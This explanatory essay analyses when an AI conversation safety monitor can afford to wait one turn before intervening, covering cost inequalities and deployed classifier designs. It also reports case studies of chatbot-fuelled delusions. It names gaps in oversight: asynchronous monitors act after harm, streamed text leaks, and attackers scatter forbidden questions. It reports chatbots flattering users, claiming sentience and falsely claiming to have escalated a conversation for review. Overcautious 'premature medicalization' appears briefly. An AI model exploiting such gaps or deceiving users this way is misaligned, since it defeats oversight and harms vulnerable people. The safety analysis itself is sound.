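# When a safety monitor can wait one conversational turn before it intervenes

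## What a conversation monitor can do in one turn

A conversation monitor is a program that runs beside an AI assistant and scores, at every turn, how likely it is that harm is under way. Companies that offer assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use monitors to catch requests for help with weapons or hacking, and to catch agents (AI systems that act through software tools) doing things their users never asked for. A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply or, for an agent, one proposed action and its result. The monitor intervenes when the score reaches a threshold, perhaps by blocking a reply, stopping the agent or calling in a person.

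A single turn often gives little evidence of a user's intent. A question about lethal doses can come from a nurse or a poisoner, and the next message may well show which. This is a reason to let the monitor wait one more turn before it intervenes, but the risk of waiting depends first on when in the turn the monitor runs.

### Four places to act

Suppose an assistant has access to a small company's file storage. An employee writes that a contractor left on bad terms last week, asks how to get into the contractor's account, and wants the project folder gone by Monday. The assistant gives the employee instructions for resetting the password, then proposes a command that would delete the folder. The employee could be an administrator tidying up or someone destroying the record of a dispute. Suspicion would mostly fade if the employee next gave a ticket number and mentioned that the legal department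 has a copy, but it would be confirmed if the employee asked how to keep the legal department from noticing.

The earliest point at which a monitor can act is on the employee's message, before the model has generated a word. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) considers this case, which it calls the prompt-only setting, because blocking the message saves the computation needed for a reply. But much of the harm lies in the reply. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same series of questions can stay safe if the model gives only general guidance and become harmful if a reply supplies working details. A monitor that sees only the questions therefore has to block too many safe conversations or miss too many harmful ones.

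The monitor can instead act on the finished reply before the user sees it. Shen and colleagues built TurnGate to do this. It takes the conversation so far, the new message and the candidate reply as input, then either passes the reply or replaces it with a refusal. It is meant to catch the closure turn, the first turn whose reply would complete what a user needs to do harm. In the example, such a monitor could distinguish a reply that points to the company's admin handbook from one that gives a method for getting around two-factor login.

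Once the instructions are delivered, nothing can take them back. The monitor can still end the conversation, alert a person, or, if it is quick enough, stop the agent before the deletion. It can also act on the delete command before the command runs, when the score applies to a specific command and folder and the folder still exists.

Streaming makes it harder to separate acting before delivery from acting after it, because many chat services send a reply piece by piece while the model is still writing. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) sorts safety classifiers by whether they decide before, during or after generation, but harm depends on delivery, since a finished reply does no harm if no one has seen it. Li, Sheng and colleagues, in *From Judgment to Interference*, describe the dilemma for a classifier that needs the complete reply. The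 service can either show the text immediately and withdraw it later, when the user may have read it, or hold the text back and delay replies for everyone.

Li and colleagues' own monitor checks a reply token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). After seeing, on average, the first 18% of a reply, it came close to the accuracy of classifiers that read the whole reply. If the service streams without a buffer, that 18% is already on the user's screen. It may include harmful content, because harmful words are spread roughly evenly through the replies in their dataset.

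### A delay is not a hold

In a one-turn delay, the monitor lets the current reply or action go through despite a suspicious score. It decides whether to intervene at the same point in the next turn, using both turns as evidence. The drawback is that anything harmful between those two points also gets through.

A hold keeps back the reply or action while a further check runs, which adds a delay. As a rough guide to its length, the classification step in *SHIELD* (2025), a research system for models that take images as well as text, took 1.23 seconds per input with one small model and 2.65 seconds with another.

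The two buy different things. A hold buys a better look at the same evidence, from a larger model or from a person, while a delay buys new evidence. No amount of extra computing on the employee's first message will turn up the ticket number in the second. (The word has another use in the literature: Zhang and colleagues speak of a "delay" because a system must generate a reply before it can judge whether to show it. No text reaches the user while that happens, so theirs is a hold.)

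The same one-turn delay lets different things out at each of the four places:

| Where the monitor acts | What it has to go on | What a one-turn delay releases |
|---|---|---|
| On the message | The employee's request | The password instructions and the deletion, both unread |
| On the finished reply | The request and the instructions | The instructions, as scored, and then the deletion |
| After delivery | The request and the instructions, already out | The deletion and the reply to the employee's next message |
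| Before the tool call | The delete command and the folder it names | The deletion |

The deletion appears in every row because the employee writes again only after the assistant has finished. A monitor that counts its delay in user messages therefore lets through every command the agent runs in between, unless a separate check covers tool calls. A monitor on the delete command gets its next turn sooner, but the new evidence is likely to be a line confirming that the folder is gone.

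### Why waiting looks attractive

A false alarm is an intervention in a conversation where no harm was under way, and a miss is a harmful turn that scores below the threshold. Suppose that 1% of harmless turns score above the threshold. If turns are independent, the probability that a harmless conversation of 50 turns has no false alarms is 0.99^50, or 0.605, so about 40% of such conversations have at least one. The average run length, which is the mean number of harmless turns between false alarms, is 1/0.01, or 100 turns.

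If the monitor waits one turn and intervenes only when two turns in a row cross the threshold, any given pair of consecutive harmless turns triggers it with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. With the same classifier and threshold, the average run length rises from 100 turns to about 10,100, and the share of harmless 50-turn conversations with a false alarm drops from 40% to about 0.5%.

The gain also shows in how far one should believe an alarm. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable a score is if harm is under way than if it is not. Say that 80% of harmful turns cross the threshold, against 1% of harmless ones; the likelihood ratio of a crossing is then 80. The rule for updating is

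odds of harm after the score = odds of harm before × likelihood ratio.

If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the odds of harm before any score are 1 to 999. One threshold crossing multiplies the odds by 80, making them 80 to 999. The posterior probability (the probability of harm given the score) is then about 7%, so about 93 of every 100 interventions at this point would be in harmless conversations. A second crossing multiplies the odds by 80 again, making them 6,400 to 999 and raising the posterior probability to 86%.

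The patient rule misses more harmful conversations because it requires two crossings in a row. A harmful conversation crosses the threshold on both of two given turns with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the patient rule misses 36% of harmful conversations over those turns, while a rule that acts on any single crossing would miss 4%. Rules that add up evidence over turns can avoid some of these extra misses.

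These calculations assume that turns are independent, but in real conversations they aren't. A toxicologist asking about lethal doses, for example, will score high turn after turn. If a harmless turn that follows a false crossing has an even chance of crossing too, the likelihood ratio of the second crossing is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and the posterior probability rises only from 7% to 11%. The 40% figure also shrinks, because the false alarms are concentrated in fewer conversations. Estimating the benefit of a delay therefore requires measuring how often harmless conversations that have crossed once cross again on the next turn, which can't be worked out from the per-turn rate alone.

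A better classifier can also prevent some false alarms, without letting a turn through first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. If every flag is a false alarm and exchanges are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 exchanges falls from about 17% to 2.5%.

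### Where deployed monitors sit

Broadly, in the monitors that large companies describe in public, checks for weapons and hacking content can block it before delivery, and checks on an agent's conduct run alongside the agent.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes both kinds. To guard against biological, chemical and cyber misuse, a fast classifier scans every conversation for these topics and passes anything relevant to a slower reasoning model, which blocks high-risk responses. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers, which look for patterns in the model's internal state as it generates. When a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system holds the reply, possibly partway through, by pausing the stream to the user while a separate check runs. It then blocks the reply or resumes it.

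OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, describes a stricter version for users who may be violating its policies, in which the first token appears only if the check passes. OpenAI does not state how long these holds last. Its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users only that a response can take longer than usual.

Even when a monitor blocks a reply before delivery is complete, part of it can reach the user. OpenAI applies extra blocks to requests that look like cyber misuse from some business customers whose data it does not retain. If the reply is streamed, the error can arrive partway through, when some of the text may already have been sent. Monitors also miss some harmful cases. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, an earlier model with the same two-tier design, reports the system's recall, the share of harmful cases it caught, on a deliberately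 hard test set as 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. In biology, recall was 87.7% on prompts and 89.7% on generated text, both below the combined figure, which suggests that checking each catches cases the other check misses. In cybersecurity, recall was 74.9% on prompts and 79.8% on generated text, the latter close to the combined figure.

Anthropic's system also covers both positions. The classifier that Cunningham and colleagues describe scores the user's prompt first and then the reply in batches of tokens as the model produces them, always with the prompt in view. Seeing both together matters against attackers who scatter a forbidden question across, for example, the functions of a computer program and have the model reassemble it. Hired testers found 2 serious holes in 226,000 attempts against an early version of this design, and 13 in 695,000 against the older design, which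 judged prompts and replies separately. The newer design's rate is less than half the older one's, but two is a small count to base a comparison on. The later version, which had the 0.05% flag rate, runs a check that uses very little compute on everything and a more compute-intensive one only on what the first check flags. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists real-time classifier guards and offline monitoring as separate measures against chemical and biological weapons, so Anthropic also reviews conversations after the fact.

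OpenAI's misalignment monitor is a clear example of a check that can come too late. It reads an agent's written reasoning and actions, looking for problems such as unauthorized data transfers or destructive changes that the user did not request. But it runs asynchronously, alongside the agent's work, and OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, adds that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. An alert marked as paused shows only that OpenAI registered a block, so the developer still has to check whether the agent's work stopped.

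The response to an alarm depends on the product. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users may be able to review a paused task and let it continue, but when software calls the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On mobile, a stopped chat also sometimes cannot resume, according to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* Some requests through the programming interface carry no lasting record of the conversation, so the monitor can send an alert but cannot stop anything automatically. One older programming interface has no misalignment monitoring.

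Safeguards can also check a tool call before it runs. OpenAI tested how its models react when one such safeguard, auto-review, rejects an agent's command, and reports that Astra never tried to get around it. OpenAI also advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions, which in effect holds each action until a person has made a second check.

The slowest reviews are of accounts, and they take effect long after the replies have been sent. Under the rules for GPT-5 and later models, OpenAI warns an organization whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, and cuts off its access if such requests continue past a set period, usually seven days.

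Anyone who adds a one-turn delay to an asynchronous monitor should account for the commands the agent will run before the score arrives. If the agent has already run three commands by then, waiting one more turn lets it run a fourth.

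## How to work out what one more turn costs

A short calculation shows when the evidence from one more turn is worth the harm that the turn may do.

### The waiting inequality

Suppose the monitor scores messages from the employee who wants the departed contractor's folder deleted. Let p be the probability that harm is under way, given the conversation so far. If the employee is destroying evidence, assume for now that intervening immediately prevents the harm. If the employee is an administrator tidying up, intervening is a false alarm and costs F. The expected cost of intervening now is therefore (1 − p)F.

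Waiting can go wrong in more ways. If harm is under way, the extra turn does the added harm, D. The second look then catches a share s of real cases, and each case it misses costs a further loss, M. If no harm is under way, the second look still gives a false alarm with probability f. The expected cost of waiting is

p(D + (1 − s)M) + (1 − p)fF.

Waiting is better than acting when this comes to less than (1 − p)F, which simplifies to

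p(D + (1 − s)M) < (1 − p)(1 − f)F.

The left side is the expected harm that waiting allows, and the right side is the expected benefit of avoiding false interventions by taking a second look.

Suppose F = 1, so that every other loss is a multiple of the loss from one false intervention, and suppose f = 0.2, s = 0.9 and M = 5. If the storage service keeps deleted folders for a month, somebody can restore the folder in a few minutes, and D might be 0.5. Waiting is then better while p is below about 0.44. If the folder holds the only record of a dispute, D might be 100, and waiting is better only while p is below about 0.008.

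It may help to count cases. In 100 conversations with p = 0.3, harm is under way in 30, and the costs add up as follows:

| Source of cost | Act now | Wait, D = 0.5 | Wait, D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False interventions | 70 | 14 | 14 |
| Added harm | 0 | 15 | 3,000 |
| Cases the second look misses | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 70 | 44 | 3,029 |

The monitor can also do nothing at either look, which has an expected cost of p(D + M). With these numbers, acting on a second alarm is worthwhile only if p is above about 0.043. Below that, the intervention would prevent the loss of 5 too rarely to justify its cost of 1. So for the recoverable folder, the monitor should do nothing below 0.043, wait for a second look between 0.043 and 0.44, and act above that. *CATWAY* (2026), which uses stated costs to work out when a robot should carry out a command, ask about it or refuse, similarly finds that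 asking is best between two thresholds, provided that the upper one is above the lower.

Waiting is never the best choice for the irreplaceable folder, because it beats acting only when p is below 0.008 and beats doing nothing only when p is above 0.043. By the second look the folder is gone, and only a loss of 5 can still be prevented. The monitor therefore has to decide on the evidence it already has, and should act once p exceeds F/(F + D + M), or about 0.009.

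### Four questions about the next turn

Few operators will have numbers like these to hand. But the inequality depends on things that one can ask about any kind of harm:

1. How much lasting harm can the next turn add?
2. Can anyone undo that harm, and who?
3. Will there be a next turn?
4. Will the next turn bring new evidence?

D is the harm that one more turn can add, so it covers only what happens between the monitor's two looks. If the assistant has already given the employee the password instructions, the harm from them is the same whether the monitor acts now or later, so D excludes it. Commands that an agent runs before the second look count toward D.

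Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, argues that reversibility is better treated as a matter of cost than as a yes or no. He also notes that a permanent loss isn't necessarily an important one, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too. Repair can also be partial. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a cleared forest that may grow back looking much the same but with different ecological features. D is therefore the cost of the repair plus whatever the repair can't restore.

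D also depends on whether someone who can restore the folder notices the loss before the backup expires. If we score the loss at 0.5 when the folder is restored and 100 when it is gone for good, and there is a 10% chance that nobody notices in time, then D is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 100, or about 10.5. The probability below which waiting is better than acting falls from 0.44 to about 0.07. A backup that only the suspected employee knows about does little to reduce D.

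**A delay works only if the user writes again, and often the user doesn't.** In WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large public collections of chatbot conversations, more than 60% and 67% of conversations respectively end after a single message and reply, according to *ThoughtTrace* (2026). *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of 142,808 publicly shared conversations, has a median of two turns and a mean of 4.62. Conversation length also varies by product. In an analysis of that collection, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports a median of one exchange for the search assistant Perplexity and three each for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) found that 24.3% of conversations with a company's customer-service agents had only one user turn.

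Waiting fails if the conversation ends, because the harmful reply has already been sent and the monitor never gets a second look. If the user writes again with probability c, the second look catches a share cs of real cases and gives a false alarm in a share cf of harmless ones, so cs and cf replace s and f in the inequality. For the recoverable folder, the limit for waiting falls from 0.44 to 0.29 when c is 0.76, roughly the customer-service figure after the first turn, and to 0.20 when c is 0.4, close to WildChat's figure.

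This treats an ended conversation as a missed case, which overstates the loss from waiting when the harm can only happen inside the conversation and stops when the user leaves. In other cases it may understate the loss. A user who has just received the last missing detail has less reason to write again than one who is still browsing, so c could be lowest where harm is under way. One turn can also take any amount of time. If the user doesn't reply for a week, the monitor's second look is delayed by a week.

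The cost of waiting depends partly on whether the next turn will bring new evidence. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) gives some idea of how much people reveal as they go on. It tracked nine kinds of information in users' messages, such as a budget, a location, a use case or a correction, across 670 commercial conversations and 7,463 from a public research collection. About one follow-up message in five added a kind that had not come up before (19.4% in the commercial conversations and 21.2% in the public collection). In commercial conversations with at least five user turns, a median of 24.5% of the user's eventual vocabulary had appeared after the first turn and 42.9% after the second.

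These are mostly the details of ordinary requests, and a budget doesn't show whether someone means harm. The keyword rules are also conservative, so they miss some new information. Still, the next message may not settle the matter.

Waiting can't help if the next turn gives the monitor no new information. Suppose the second look gives an alarm equally often in harmful and harmless conversations, so that s = f. The expected cost of waiting is then a weighted average of the costs of acting now and of doing nothing, plus some added harm, and an average can't be lower than both costs. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states the general version for assistants that ask their users questions: a question has no positive information value if the answer doesn't change the assistant's beliefs, its permissions, or the value of its later actions.

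If only some false alarms repeat, waiting still helps, but less. In the toxicologist example, the chance of a second false crossing is even, so f is 0.5. Using that value for the recoverable folder lowers its limit from 0.44 to 0.33. Deception lowers s instead. An employee can easily make up a ticket number, and if such stories get past the second look in half of real cases, the limit is 0.21.

### Three shapes of harm

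D can also change from one turn to the next, so a delay that did little harm early in a conversation may do much more later.

Some harm grows by a small, steady amount each turn, as when an assistant keeps agreeing with a user's increasingly distorted account of a quarrel. The figures D = 0.5 and M = 5 fit this pattern, with half a unit of harm per turn and ten more turns if the second look misses. One delay does little harm, but an operator who reapplies the inequality each turn can end up approving delay after delay, and ten delays do as much harm as a miss. It helps to have mild interventions available. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) reports that long conversations are much more prone to growing harm than single exchanges, but that aggressive intervention leads to needless refusals. Its monitor, TrajSafe, can therefore give the assistant instructions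 that range from a light safety reminder, through probing the user's intent, to refusal. Liang (2026), in *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models*, proves for a broad class of detection problems that a larger penalty on delay means stopping earlier.

Other harm builds up over several turns but completes at one of them, the closure turn. Before that turn, D is the loss from completion multiplied by the chance that the next reply will be the closure turn. If the loss is 100 and the chance is 1%, D is only 1. But if nothing later catches a case that the second look misses, M is also 100, and with s = 0.9 the misses contribute 10. Waiting then beats acting only below about 0.07. Raising s to 0.99 would lift that limit to about 0.29. Early in such a conversation, the quality of the second look therefore matters much more than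 the harm in the next reply.

When training their monitor, Shen and colleagues penalize false interventions, missed closures, and blocking a harmful conversation too early. The inequality leaves out the last of these. They penalize early blocking because the replies before closure are still harmless and useful, and the penalty can shrink as the block gets closer to the closure turn. Including this penalty makes waiting somewhat more attractive, provided the monitor can tell that closure is not one reply away.

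A deadline produces much the same shape. In one task of the 2026 eRisk competition, systems read a person's online discussions round by round and decide when to raise an alert for depression. An alert is final, while a decision to wait can change in the next round. As *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (2026), one of the entries, sets out, a correct alert at round k costs this fraction of a complete miss:

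1 − 1/(1 + e^(k − 50)).

Waiting from round 7 to round 8 adds almost no penalty. Waiting from round 49 to round 50 adds 0.23 of the penalty for a miss, which is nearly as much as two false alarms, since the competition scores each false alarm at 0.13 of a miss. The choice of 50 is a scoring convention, not evidence about when help comes too late. But it shows how a formula can describe a situation where waiting does little harm for many rounds and then suddenly does much more.

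The remaining case is harm that happens entirely in one turn, such as the deletion of a folder that has no backup. D is already the whole loss when the monitor first looks, and M is small because little is left to save. As in the earlier result for D = 100, no value of p makes waiting the best choice.

### When the intervention can't be undone

So far F has been small, as it would be for a refusal that a legitimate user can get past by explaining. Some interventions are much harder to undo. A company can reopen an account it closed by mistake, but the owner may have missed a deadline in the meantime, and a mistaken emergency call can bring police to someone's door.

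Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines how uncertainty about environmental costs should affect decisions on development. In its example, as Sunstein recounts it, the authorities can either preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. If they preserve it now, they can still log it later, but logging can't be undone. Logging therefore has to be worth enough more than preservation to make up for the lost chance to decide with better information. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the case of a ring road through public forests around Paris to show that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

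Averaging the possible outcomes leaves out the chance to change course. In the OECD chapter's example, a forest is worth either 320 or 60 if preserved, and 140 if preserved for now and developed later. At even odds, committing to preserve it forever is worth 190 on average. A planner who waits to find out will preserve the forest if it is worth 320 and develop it if it is worth only 60, for an average of 230. The difference of 40 is the value of keeping the choice open. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves that this value is never negative and notes that postponing gains nothing if the decision maker learns nothing by waiting.

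Under the rule in Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), a company should commit to an irreversible project only if the loss from delay exceeds the probability that the next period will reveal the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. The waiting inequality has the same form, with the intervention as the commitment. The loss from delay is p(D + (1 − s)M), the probability of discovering a mistake is (1 − p)(1 − f), and the size of the mistake is F. Bernanke also showed that waiting is valuable only because it might reveal bad news about the project, which for a monitor means evidence that clears the user. If another turn only strengthens the case for intervening, the monitor gains nothing by waiting, since it would have been right to intervene a turn earlier. When the user is about to leave, the monitor is in the same position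 as a company in the last period and can't defer.

The best evidence on how large F can be for one severe intervention comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where anyone worried about a person's mental state can call a hotline and request an evaluation. An official approves 84% of these requests. Police then take the person to an emergency department, where a physician can order up to five days in hospital against the person's will. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) uses the fact that some physicians hospitalize more readily than others and that patients are assigned to them almost at random. Among patients whom some physicians would hospitalize and others would not, hospitalization raised the probability of death by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%. It raised the probability of a violent crime charge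 by 2.6 points, from a base of 3.3%. Employment and earnings also fell, which may be part of the explanation. About 43% of the people evaluated were patients on whom physicians would disagree, according to Liberty Street Economics, a New York Fed blog.

The study measures the effect of a hospital stay, which not every emergency call leads to, and it gives no evidence against hospitalizing people in clear danger. But a monitor would consider waiting in uncertain cases, and it would be a mistake to assume that an emergency call is the harmless, cautious choice in those. If D and M are both 100 and the harm from a false intervention is 1, waiting is better than acting only while p is below 0.007. If that harm is 50, the limit is about 0.27. The study also casts doubt on the assumption that acting now prevents the harm the monitor is trying to avert. If an intervention prevents only half of it,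 D and M each count for half, and the limit rises from about 0.27 to about 0.42.

This does not justify waiting in general. Sunstein objects to simple rules of precaution because any choice can cause irreversible losses, and he thinks "wait and learn" makes sense only when little is lost by waiting. When neither the harm nor the intervention can be undone, the operator has to compare how bad each would be, or find a milder step that keeps both options open.

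### If D and F are guesses

One objection is that nobody can measure D and F, since there is no common unit for comparing the harm of refusing a frightened person with the harm of deleting folders. Fields with more experience haven't solved this either. *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026) leaves clinical experts to decide how heavily to weigh misses and false alarms, because the weights depend heavily on the application. It weighs the two equally in its own comparison between men and women, but recommends that real deployments penalize misses more.

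Sunstein takes the objection further, arguing that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from a sum of money, and that putting them on a single scale distorts what people care about. The same seems true of a death. But any threshold for intervening weighs harm against false interventions, whether or not anyone chose the ratio. If the second look has a false-alarm rate of 0.2, an operator who waits when the probability of a real case is below 1% and acts when it is above is treating the expected harm of waiting in a real case as equal to about 80 false interventions. It seems better to check whether that number is defensible.

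The number also doesn't need to be precise. Only the ratios between the costs matter, because multiplying D, M and F by ten leaves the inequality unchanged. The table shows the value of p below which waiting beats acting if the original estimates of D or F are wrong by a factor of ten, with M still at 5:

| Actual costs | Estimated D = 0.5 | Estimated D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 44% | 0.8% |
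| D ten times larger | 13% | 0.08% |
| D ten times smaller | 59% | 7.1% |
| F ten times larger | 89% | 7.4% |
| F ten times smaller | 7.4% | 0.08% |
| D ten times larger, F ten times smaller | 1.4% | 0.008% |
| D ten times smaller, F ten times larger | 94% | 43% |

In every row, the monitor should act at once on the harm with the large D if p is above 43%, and should not act yet on the harm with the small D if p is below 1.4%. The two estimates of D differ by a factor of 200, so the harm with the larger D still has the lower threshold even if its estimate is ten times too high and the other is ten times too low. An operator can therefore sort harms into those that allow a wait and those that don't long before agreeing on how bad any of them is.

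The exact threshold for the small harm is unreliable because it could be anywhere from 1.4% to 94%, too wide a range to give much guidance. Decisions based on the 7% that a single threshold crossing produced in the earlier example are also sensitive to error. The original estimates favor waiting on the small harm and acting on the large one, but one tenfold error can make waiting and acting about equally good in either case, and two can reverse either choice.

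Errors in estimating D do the least harm where the threshold is least certain. At p = 0.3, an operator who waits because D looks like 0.5, when it is really 5, does about as much harm per conversation as one false intervention. Waiting when D is really 100 does about as much harm as 30 false interventions.

Very large values of D cause a different problem. At D = 10,000, the monitor should act once p exceeds about 0.01%. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, p starts at 0.1%, ten times that threshold, so the monitor would have to block everyone. A score is then the wrong tool for deciding whether to intervene. It makes more sense to use a safeguard mild enough to apply every time, such as asking for confirmation before any permanent deletion.

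## Harms that build up over many turns

A harm that builds up may never produce a turn that looks dangerous. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) define such cases by three conditions in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*: the conversation as a whole breaks a policy, every turn scores below the threshold when scored alone, and a score that takes the history into account crosses its own threshold. A monitor that judges each turn alone never raises an alarm in these cases, so it has nothing to delay. Only a monitor that tracks the conversation can choose to wait, and whether it should depends on how much one more turn adds.

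### Delusions that grow with the conversation

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the longest records, the chat histories of 19 users who reported psychological harm, mostly from conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A language model labeled the 391,562 messages in these logs. It labeled 15.5% of user messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of chatbot messages as implying that the chatbot was sentient.

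The messages are spread over 4,761 conversations, or about 250 conversations per user. The median conversation has only 14 messages, or about seven turns. A monitor that resets with each conversation would therefore repeatedly lose its record of the earlier ones.

These logs show how far the delusions went, but they have no comparison group and don't isolate the effect of conversation length. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, come closer to isolating it. They took 589 stretches of up to 20 messages from 18 users' histories and had newer models write the next reply at each point, then added earlier messages from the same conversation. Each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies, such as endorsing a user's delusion, by about 4 percentage points, and the rate of replies expressing attachment to the user by about 6 points. Both estimates allow for how often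 the chatbot had already behaved that way. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages.

A hundred messages are about 50 turns, so one more turn raises the rate of delusional replies by about 0.08 percentage points. The rate was 15.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the original short stretches. Most of the added harm from one more turn therefore comes from the roughly one-in-six chance that the next reply is delusional, and very little comes from making later replies worse. The choice of model affects the rate far more than one extra turn does, since the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 64.1%.

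The researchers chose stretches in which the original chatbot had misbehaved, so rates in ordinary conversations should be much lower. But the original transcript always continues unchanged, so a new model's bad reply never affects what the user writes next. Without that feedback between user and chatbot, the measured growth may be slower than the true growth.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) studied how soon models detect a user's delusions. In late 2025 they sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one per day, from a fictional user who is stressed and isolated and whose odd experiences slowly turn into psychotic beliefs. Four psychology students rated every reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 first described the situation in clinical terms on day 3 and GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7. Six models first did so between days 21 and 26, and four never did.

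Noticing the signs did not always lead to a useful response. Claude Haiku 4.5 told the user to stop talking to it while the signs were still mild, which Sterna and colleagues class as premature medicalization. GPT-5.1 Instant had settled on a clinical reading by day 21 but never advised the user to step away from the chatbot.

In this script, a monitor that waited one message would act on day 4 instead of day 3, or on day 22 instead of day 21. That one-day delay is small compared with the three weeks that separate the models, and waiting early in the conversation might spare a user an unwarranted diagnosis. However, each model had only one conversation, and the script fixed how fast the user got worse.

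Other simulations move even faster. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) places early delusions at turns 4 to 6, and the conversations in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) last 20 turns. Real users may take weeks to reach the same point, so an operator should not use tests like these to set the detection window (the number of turns after harm begins within which an alarm still helps).

### Allan Brooks's million words

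In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. The exchange ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, according to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*. Nothing intervened in the conversation, and Brooks stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from Google's Gemini. He has since sued OpenAI, and his *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that he had used ChatGPT as an ordinary work tool for nearly two years beforehand. If so, the account's long harmless history was poor evidence that the next conversation would be safe.

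Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the whole record with Brooks's permission and applied classifiers that OpenAI had developed in research with MIT and released publicly. The classifiers repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages (Adler, 2025, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*). More than 85% of the messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique (Landymore, *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*).

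These flags come from Adler's later analysis, so they don't show that OpenAI received an alarm at the time and ignored it. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem but had not connected their signal to the rest of its safety system. OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and started encouraging breaks in long sessions.

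The other ways of getting help also failed. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report itself, it assured him that it had sent the conversation for human review, which it could not do. When he wrote to OpenAI's support team about the psychological harm, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

It is hard to say how early the classifiers could have justified an alarm, because chatbots agree with people in harmless conversations too. Suppose the agreement classifier flags 85% of messages when harm is under way and 50% when it isn't. The 50% figure is invented, because Adler's analysis covers only one record, and that record is harmful. A flagged message then has a likelihood ratio of 1.7, and an unflagged one has a ratio of 0.3. If messages were independent, about 26 of them would typically raise the odds of harm from 1:999 to 1:1 in a harmful conversation.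 Flags are far from independent when a chatbot flatters everyone, so the real number would be higher. But even ten times as many turns, at ten minutes each, would fit into the first 45 hours of a 300-hour exchange.

The whole exchange would last 1,800 turns at the same assumed pace. At the 15.6% rate for GPT-5.4 in *DelusionEval*, a one-turn delay would let through 0.16 delusional replies on average, while never intervening would let through about 280. A one-turn delay is reasonable only if the monitor can't keep extending it.

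An operator who permits a wait should therefore count turns from the first alarm and ensure that someone or something intervenes when the wait ends. The count should also carry over between conversations. If it restarted each time, the monitor could have waited about 250 separate times for the average user in the chat logs. One of those users saved a message that restored the chatbot's adopted personality and pasted it into new conversations, so the delusion carried over from one conversation to the next.

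A harm that builds slowly can also become an emergency in a single message. Alex Taylor, another ChatGPT user, had come to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. In April 2025, Nolan reports, Taylor told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood" and to provoke the police into shooting him, and he died that way the same day. ChatGPT's first replies appeared to encourage him before its safety filters took effect. A message like Taylor's needs a separate check that acts immediately, even if the monitor for slow harms is set to wait.

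### Emotional dependence and drift

There is less evidence on how fast people become dependent on a chatbot. OpenAI estimates that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. These figures help to set a monitor's starting probability, but they cover a single week and don't measure how fast dependence grows.

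In the chat logs, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it back within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations also went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The romantic messages may not have caused this, since users who were already attached may both write more and declare their affection more often.

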